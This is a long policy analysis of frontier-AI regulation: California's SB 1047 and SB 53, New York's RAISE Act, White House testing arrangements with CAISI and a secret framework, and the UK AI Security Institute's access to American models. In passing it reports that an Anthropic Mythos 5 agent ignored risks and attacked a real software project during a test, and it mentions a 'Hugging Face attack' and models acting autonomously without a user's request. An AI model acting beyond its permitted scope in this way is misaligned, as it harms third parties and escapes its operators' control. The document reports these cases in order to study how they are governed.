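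SB 53, which Newsom later signed, makes his stated reasons for the veto harder to accept. It keeps the two features he had criticised most specifically. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on companies with large revenues, and it doesn't distinguish between high-risk and everyday uses. It differs most from the vetoed bill in what developers must do and what they risk if they don't, which had been the industry's main concerns. This doesn't prove that lobbying decided the veto, since Newsom also had new expert advice by 2025.

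### From the working group to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise on frontier models. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group's final report of 17 June 2025 endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The group favoured transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party assessment.

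Wiener had introduced SB 53 that winter and followed the group's work closely, as Tech Policy Press reported. This time the governor's office took part before the vote. In the signing announcement from the Office of the Governor of California (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Two of the three groups that had sponsored SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53, so the change did not come from replacing the bill's backers.

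The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with the enacted text of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces.

| Duty or power | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Computing threshold kept; cost test replaced |
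| Written safety plan | Must meet set requirements and be specific enough to check | Must describe the company's approach to ten subjects | Kept, but looser |
| Publishing and following the plan | Required | Required | Kept |
| Explaining changes to the plan | Publish the new version | Publish the new version and a justification | Added |
| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Required | Not required | Dropped |
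| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Annual independent audit | From 2026 | Not required; the plan must describe any use of outside assessors | Dropped |
| Report when a model is released | Compliance statement to the attorney general within 30 days | Public report, including test summaries from large developers | Replaced |
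| Catastrophic risk from internal use | Same assessment and ban as for release | Regular summaries to the state | Ban replaced with reporting |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days | Kept, but slower and narrower |
| False statements | Banned about the safety plan | Also banned about catastrophic risk | Widened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents | Kept, but narrower |
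| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Created | Not created | Dropped |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need for harm | Much smaller, but available sooner |

Several changes that Anthropic requested in 2024 and Wiener refused therefore appeared in SB 53 a year later, including the 15-day deadline and the removal of checks on cloud customers. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

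Anthropic endorsed SB 53, preferring its disclosure rules to what it called SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". It still wanted federal rules, but argued that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined a comparable federal or European scheme. The law includes a narrow version of this idea, which lets state officials accept an equally strict federal system for reporting incidents. Meta called the bill a positive step. A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

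The duty to justify changes deals with one weakness of voluntary safety frameworks. A large developer that drops its limits on dangerous capabilities, as xAI did in August 2025, now has 30 days to publish its reasons, though the law doesn't require those reasons to be good.

### New York, Illinois and a second round in California

New York made the same retreat in less time. In June 2025, its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included a ban, much like SB 1047's, on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, completed in March 2026, removed the ban and brought the act's wording close to SB 53's. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90% and replaced a definition based on computing spending with California's $500 million revenue test.

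New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents, so its law isn't simply a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the agreed version while still calling for a federal law. But Leading the Future, a political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor, who was running for Congress. Andreessen Horowitz had also fought SB 1047.

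Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of companies' compliance, starting in 2028. California had given up a similar measure.

California returned to outside assessment in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813. The law establishes a framework for independent third parties to assess the safety risks of AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. McNerney, the bill's author, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so". AB 1405, from the same month, concerns the assessors and began in 2025 as a proposal by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to make AI auditors enrol with the state and to let people report misconduct by auditors. Such rules matter because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has an incentive to pick a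 lenient one.

### Why Congress passed no equivalent

Wiener said in August 2024 that he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had regulated AI safety, according to LAist. He called Congress paralysed and said that, apart from a law on TikTok, it had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a federal AI law needs support from both parties. Republicans mostly wanted lighter regulation, while many Democrats wanted binding duties. They also disagreed about what a federal law would do to state laws. Many companies want a federal law because it would replace the state ones. Legislators who like the state rules have little reason to give them up unless the federal rules are at least as strong. Each new state law makes companies want a national standard more, but it also adds to what those legislators would have to give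 up.

Some federal politicians tried to block state laws without agreeing on a replacement. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July, after objections from state officials in both parties. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed at the end of the year.

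Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome and to make states with such laws ineligible for some broadband funding. Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state rules. His advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would leave in place state rules on child safety, data centres and governments' own purchases of AI.

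The order cannot cancel a state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but an executive order overrides a state only if Congress has given the president that power. The order's other routes are limited too:

- The Justice Department can argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. This became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states.
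- A challenge based on free speech may be more promising, because SB 53 compels companies to publish things. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content.
- Agencies can attach conditions to grants only where Congress has allowed it. A state that lost the money would keep its law.
- Regulators can override state law only within the powers Congress gave them, and Congress never gave either commission general authority over AI models.

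The order can still discourage states from passing new laws, since few want to lose funding or pay for a lawsuit. It did not stop California, whose officials were applying SB 53 in August 2026 and whose governor signed SB 813 a month later. Congress could end the dispute with a single statute. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Did the concessions make the laws better?

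The best case for the concessions is that nobody knows much about preventing AI catastrophes, so a state agency that prescribed particular tests might have forced companies to keep using bad ones. SB 53 lets developers improve their methods and requires them to publish enough for others to compare. Its penalties are also easier to use, because the attorney general can fine a developer for ignoring its own plan before anyone is hurt. SB 53 is also in force, whereas Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It became a model for New York, and both California and Illinois have since moved towards outside checks.

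Legislators, for their part, gave up the duties that mattered most. A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak plan, following it, and releasing a model that its own tests suggest is dangerous. If it breaks the plan, the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Anthropic warned in its August 2024 letter to Newsom that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It said the law also needed stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 does not impose such liability on developers for having a poor plan.

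SB 1047 defined a safety incident to include a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even without any injuries. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours under SB 1047, whereas California decided that the attack did not qualify under SB 53.

Most of the changes Wiener made to SB 1047 in August 2024 improved the bill. Removing the perjury clause and letting developers design tests after they had seen the model reduced public protection very little, and the bill still banned dangerous releases. The changes between SB 1047 and SB 53 reduced protection much more. Uncertainty about the right tests is a good reason not to write them into law, but it isn't a good reason to drop independent audits, which would show whether companies do what they claim.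 It is an even weaker reason to let a company release a model after its own chosen tests have found an unreasonable risk.

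## How has the White House changed federal oversight of frontier AI since 2025?

The White House took over the federal government's dealings with frontier developers while California and New York were writing laws. In 2025, CAISI, a small technical office in the Commerce Department, mainly handled those dealings. By the end of 2026, the security agencies and the president's staff made the main decisions, though companies still took part voluntarily. The government probably sees more of the most capable models before release than it did in 2024, but the public learns less about what officials find.

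### CAISI gets a new job

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its purpose. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and he made CAISI industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. In July, Trump's AI Action Plan assigned CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers, and to study Chinese models for security flaws and political censorship. In September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than American ones and much easier to hijack.

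A single point of contact saves developers from having to approach several agencies about the same model. But the same small staff must both manage companies' relations with the government and look for faults in their products. The DeepSeek evaluation couldn't show whether CAISI would manage both, because its findings suited both the administration and the American companies.

### A confused spring

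Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited its release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The news alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Trump administration had treated safety testing as an obstacle to innovation, but it now wanted more testing.

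CAISI lost its director that same month. The White House asked him, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in charge, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times. Some unnamed officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on how the military could use its models, but they may have been guessing.

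Chris Fall took over CAISI and resigned after a few months. The director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has since run the center on an acting basis.

Around April, Lutnick also invited two White House officials to manage the center with him, according to a report in The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

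On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that Cairncross's office had also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI systems used by federal, state and local governments. The next day, CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

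White House officials then told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order. CAISI had evidently announced a testing programme before the White House had decided who should run one. A government may reasonably want to announce its policy all at once, and there is no sign that anyone cancelled the agreements.

Trump postponed a signing ceremony for an earlier version of the order in May because he worried that it would weaken America's technological lead, Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported. He signed a revised version less than two weeks later, on 2 June. The earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed version allows 30 days.

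### What the June order set up

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a way to strengthen American cybersecurity. The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), fits that description. Much of it tells agencies to defend their own computers. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse in which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

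The part on frontier models, section 3, works as follows:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
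4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order are those before release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Some press reports instead describe them as the last month before public release. A developer can skip the whole process, because the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

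Comparing this with the reporting duty in Biden's order shows how much the approach has changed.

| | Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Trump's framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| Which models? | Those above a published computing threshold | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Which dangers? | Several, including biological weapons, hacking and self-copying | Hacking |
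| What does the government get? | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model |
| Who leads? | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Can officials stop a release? | No | No |

The new approach has advantages. A model's score on a hacking test indicates danger better than the computing power used to train it, and officials can learn more by testing the model than by reading a company's report about it. The NSA also knows far more about hacking than a civilian measurement agency does. But the threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen would not be "covered" if it was mediocre at hacking.

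Three officials lead the work: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) acting through the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through CISA. They must consult Cairncross, Kratsios and the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST. BGR found that the May draft had left the commerce secretary out of these consultations. The signed version includes him, but it doesn't require the NSA director to consult him before deciding whether a model is covered.

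The order doesn't mention CAISI. Neither does the section on AI threats in a national security memo that the White House published around the same time, according to the Hindustan Times' reprint. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

### The reports stop

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models and sharing the results within government.

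Asked about the change, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together. Her answer doesn't explain why CAISI had to stop publishing. Officials may have feared that a detailed report would show criminals which model to use, or that CAISI's scores would undermine the NSA's classified ones. Those fears would be better reasons to leave out some details than to publish nothing, since AISI had released its results on Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April, including scores and caveats, without publishing a usable attack.

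CAISI's halt on publishing was supposed to last while officials implemented the order. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and CAISI had still not resumed in November.

OpenAI lobbied administration officials to preserve CAISI's power, and in June it published a policy blueprint that called for giving the center more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI could run sophisticated tests and had good relationships with the leading companies.

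OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer CAISI. Analysts told the Journal that the new process could disrupt companies' release plans if security officials judged a model too risky. CAISI had tested OpenAI's models for nearly two years without the power to block a release. OpenAI's support is therefore good evidence that developers find the center competent and easy to work with, but little evidence of whether it is strict enough. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, worried more about delay and warned that overzealous testing could hinder innovation, whoever ran it.

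### The secret framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete, as the order required. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Officials planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

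The official defence is that some of the tests may involve classified information. A spokesperson added that even when material is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes a better case, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so critics are wrong to expect something like drug approval. On this view, the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start in understanding new hacking abilities, which any country would want to keep to itself.

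This is a good reason to hide test questions and scores, but it doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the names of the participating companies or the government's legal authority. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts the need for some secrecy but calls for officials to publish the definitions and criteria. Otherwise, it argues, people will suspect that political connections decide how a company fares. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that, judging by leaks, the framework doesn't address many of the main concerns about AI safety.

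The secrecy may also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so those developers can't prepare for a review whose terms their biggest competitors have read. Most open-source developers may never need a review, however. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would focus on American developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software.

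On 1 September, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued four agencies for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The group's account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), claims that the administration now decides whose models can be sold and who may use them. The claim about releases goes beyond the order, which forbids compulsory approval. But a developer might still hesitate to refuse a voluntary review after the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

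The government's own list of documents gives the claim about customers more support. The two sides had reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the administration declined to produce the key records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It sent an index that describes what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site, breaks down the 60 pages:

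- the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, which the government identified as its record on legal authority;
- 28 other records, nearly all of them emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The earliest of the 28 is dated 25 June, so officials were clearing customers five weeks before they finished the framework. The government can't use the framework to forbid a release, but it influences who gets a powerful model first. Early access could greatly help a bank or software company trying to fix its systems before attackers get the same model.

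The government says it identified the partners from confidential customer lists, which is a fair reason to redact names. It also says it can't safely release any part of the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim by early November, and the framework had not been released by then.

### Six companies promise to police themselves

The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents made it harder for the White House to rely on an unpublished framework. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public but voluntary agreement, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not join.

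The accord provides for four layers of control, summarised by a law firm in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026):

1. Controls during training and use monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from entering other people's systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. Outside auditors check the controls independently.
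4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that managers act on them.

Trump described the arrangement as "tremendous self-policing" and called it "morally binding". It has no formal enforcement mechanism.

Officials and the companies set some deadlines on 3 December, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, the companies are to set up the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then.

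These dates are an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, which had none. In January, anyone will be able to ask which companies have hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to find out what the auditors discovered, because each company hires its own and the reports go to the company's board. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. None of the accord's four layers involves CAISI. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role government testing was supposed to play if companies were setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside evaluators.

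The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials whose formation Trump announced on 4 October, became responsible for answering such questions, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office and was formerly a managing partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

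Kupor went further than the accord in a CNBC interview on 12 October, reported by MeriTalk. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while government officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. He said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us" that they had done the work. He also thought developers must tell the government when problems arise, but he opposed a broad slowdown because other countries would carry on.

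Government verification would fix the accord's biggest weakness. Kupor was describing an option, though, and MeriTalk's report doesn't say which agency would check the audits or what authority it would have to demand them. Kupor pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Product liability mostly helps people after they have been harmed, and the evidence they would need might be in a confidential audit.

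The Federal Trade Commission may be able to do more. It can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored its terms would risk legal action. The commission was already investigating several developers. Ferguson has also warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, is a body of this kind. Clayton knows the model well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA. But FINRA can punish brokers because federal law requires most of them to belong to it. Without a similar law for AI, a developer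 that disliked the organisation's rules could leave.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, raised a broader objection. He told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, frames model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion. He said this leaves less attention for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's place on the Force partly addresses that concern, because his agency handles consumer protection.

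### Does closeness to the president help CAISI?

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions.

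On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center, but said that it had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and that Trump had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI risks.

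The center had lost staff, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Its work was also becoming harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave. Testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They now need to check every step, because an agent can make a serious mistake on the way to the right answer.

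Some people think closeness to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and money. There is a British precedent in the taskforce that became AISI, which answered to the prime minister as well as the technology secretary and started with £100 million. The June order left CAISI out, so its position in the Commerce Department had plainly not given it much influence. Staff who work beside the president's advisers can also warn them quickly about a dangerous model.

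If this were working, the center should be getting a larger budget, a permanent director or a clear role in the new arrangements. Reuters says it plays some part in the pre-release framework, but in early November it had neither more money nor a permanent director. The new reporting line was only weeks old, so these changes could still follow.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry or for political reasons. Nobody has produced evidence that it has altered a test result. The critics may overstate how much independence the center had to lose. The center has no basis in statute, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary, who oversees it. The White House had already removed a director, taken down an announcement and stopped the center's reports months before anyone reported the new arrangement.

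Publishing results probably protected CAISI's findings from political interference better than its place in the Commerce Department did. The public knows that the American and British institutes disagreed about o1's hacking ability only because both published their scores. If a White House official softened a finding today, outsiders would have nothing to compare it with. Britain's AISI advises the prime minister and still publishes much of its work, so a testing institute can have influence and keep publishing. So far, CAISI has given up its public reports and gained little visible influence.

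Informal arrangements also depend on who holds office. After the November elections, Trump replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to another Journal report, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, in the Hindustan Times. The center lost one of the two officials its senior staff were supposed to report to, weeks after the plan became public. Democrats, who have said the administration defers too much to technology companies, take control of Congress in January 2027. They could try to require the center to publish its assessments as a condition of funding, which would probably be easier to pass than a full frontier AI law.

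## Who controls Britain's access to American models?

American developers decide which models AISI can test, and the US government can overrule them. In September 2026 AISI did not get access to Anthropic's newest model, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. By mid-October, after weeks of talks with Washington, AISI was testing new models again. A British law could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But such a law probably wouldn't have given AISI access to the September model, because Anthropic wasn't offering that model to British customers.

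### How AISI lost access

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief. A peer replied that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes' notice of new restrictions. The US government had put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security, and Anthropic had suspended access to both. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the government had lifted the controls by 30 June. Fable 5 could then be released more widely, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for a limited group of approved US organisations.

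Anthropic released the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. It said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other countries. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, calls this the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI. But if Politico's 2024 account of the dispute over early access was right, Anthropic had already bypassed the institute with Claude 3.

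OpenAI did let AISI test its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The Cabinet Office confirmed that the testing took place before the model's public release that same week, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a Commons committee later that month that AISI did not have access to the model. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he wrote that Anthropic had made clear "that no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". According to Mint, he also pointed to the Astra test and to the "trusted relationships" that let AISI examine models representing jumps in capability across the industry. AISI still tested some of the most important models, but de Zoete could not promise access to any particular one.

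On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. It cited two anonymous sources, one of them a senior administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. The report is therefore well sourced, but neither government acknowledged the request on the record at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

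Some later accounts go further than this evidence. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Infosecurity Magazine says the administration "blocked" access. But Politico described a request, which a company can legally refuse, and these reports don't establish whether officials made it before 1 September. Anthropic said it coordinated with the government, which suggests that officials influenced who got Mythos 5.1, but the decision may still have been partly Anthropic's own.

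It is also unclear which other models AISI missed. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as covering the models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Neither company confirmed this.

### The American reason and the British reply

The senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. This concern is reasonable because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it first. American agencies would like to fix their own systems before anyone else, even an ally, has the model.

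The official also said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests of Mythos, Fable and Astra before their release, unless American officials had finished their review first each time. If they had, the policy would not necessarily exclude AISI, but it could leave the institute only a few days for testing before launch.

The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so a flaw that AISI finds may need fixing in both countries. This is a good reason to share models, but it doesn't settle who should test them first. The two governments could avoid that question by testing at the same time, as their institutes did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

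### How much access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

In his Imperial College speech the next day, Narayan said on the record that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He also said that ministers had spent several weeks working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to models before release. By saying "retain", he avoided conceding that AISI had lost any access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers never confirmed a loss beyond Mythos 5.1.

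Narayan's example, Gemini 4 Argon, is a Google model. Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so the example doesn't prove that AISI could again test new models from those two companies.

Better evidence about OpenAI appeared on 1 December, when AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version. AISI tested the model with its safeguards disabled, so OpenAI had given AISI more access than ordinary customers get. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Without access to the model, British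 officials would have had much less basis for that warning.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. In October AISI and Anthropic published their findings on the Mythos 5 agent that had attacked a real software project in July, so they were still cooperating closely. But that work concerned an older model, and by early December neither appears to have announced that AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

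### Why AISI could only ask

Because testing is voluntary, AISI has no legal remedy when a company withholds a model, even one it sells in Britain. When the company's own government is behind the refusal, persuading the company may not help, and British ministers then have to persuade that government.

AISI can complain publicly, but it will need the same company's cooperation on the next model. This may explain why British officials were polite. When asked about the model AISI hadn't received, the Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

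More money would not solve this problem. The government has backed AISI with £360 million, according to The Star. That has bought expertise that companies value, and it probably helped ministers argue for restoring access. But officials in Washington still interrupted AISI's work with a request to two companies.

Parliamentarians had asked about legal powers well before this happened. In July 2025, Clark (2025) answered one such question, in *AI Security Institute*, with the government's usual line about regulating AI at the point of use. That October, a Lords answer by Lloyd (2025), also titled *AI Security Institute*, responded to a question about binding functions by describing the institute's work as scientific research. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety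 and ARIA governance*, 2026). She was writing about the Hugging Face attack, but the question applies equally to access.

Narayan came closest to answering this question in October, when he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he could not offer a legal guarantee.

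### What Parliament could require

Parliament can pass laws about what companies do abroad, but they are hard to enforce because a British regulator mainly has power over what a company has in Britain, such as its customers, revenue and offices. The Online Safety Act, for example, covers foreign websites with many British users, and lets Ofcom fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue and ask a court to block them. When Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025, the site refused to pay and was already suing Ofcom in an American court. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to ignore a British regulator because they have London offices and many paying customers in Britain.

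A law could set conditions that a developer must meet before selling a frontier model in Britain. For example:

- AISI would receive the model, a version without safeguards and the company's own test results a fixed number of days before the British launch.
- The developer would appoint a representative in Britain who was legally answerable to a regulator.
- The developer would have to disclose dangerous test results and serious incidents, including those in other countries.
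- The regulator could delay the British launch, or suspend the service if the developer broke the rules.

Britain's medicines licensing already applies to foreign companies in this way. A drug company based abroad that wants a British licence has to submit its trial data and may have to let British inspectors into its factories there.

Such conditions work less well when a company has no immediate plans to sell the model in Britain. The table shows how far a British law could reach, and what would happen if the US government legally prohibited the company from sharing the model.

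| Situation | What British law could do | If US law forbids sharing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer wants to launch in Britain and the US together | Require testing before the British launch | The developer would probably launch only in the US |
| The developer launches in the US first | Require testing before the later British launch, when American customers already have the model | The British launch would have to wait |
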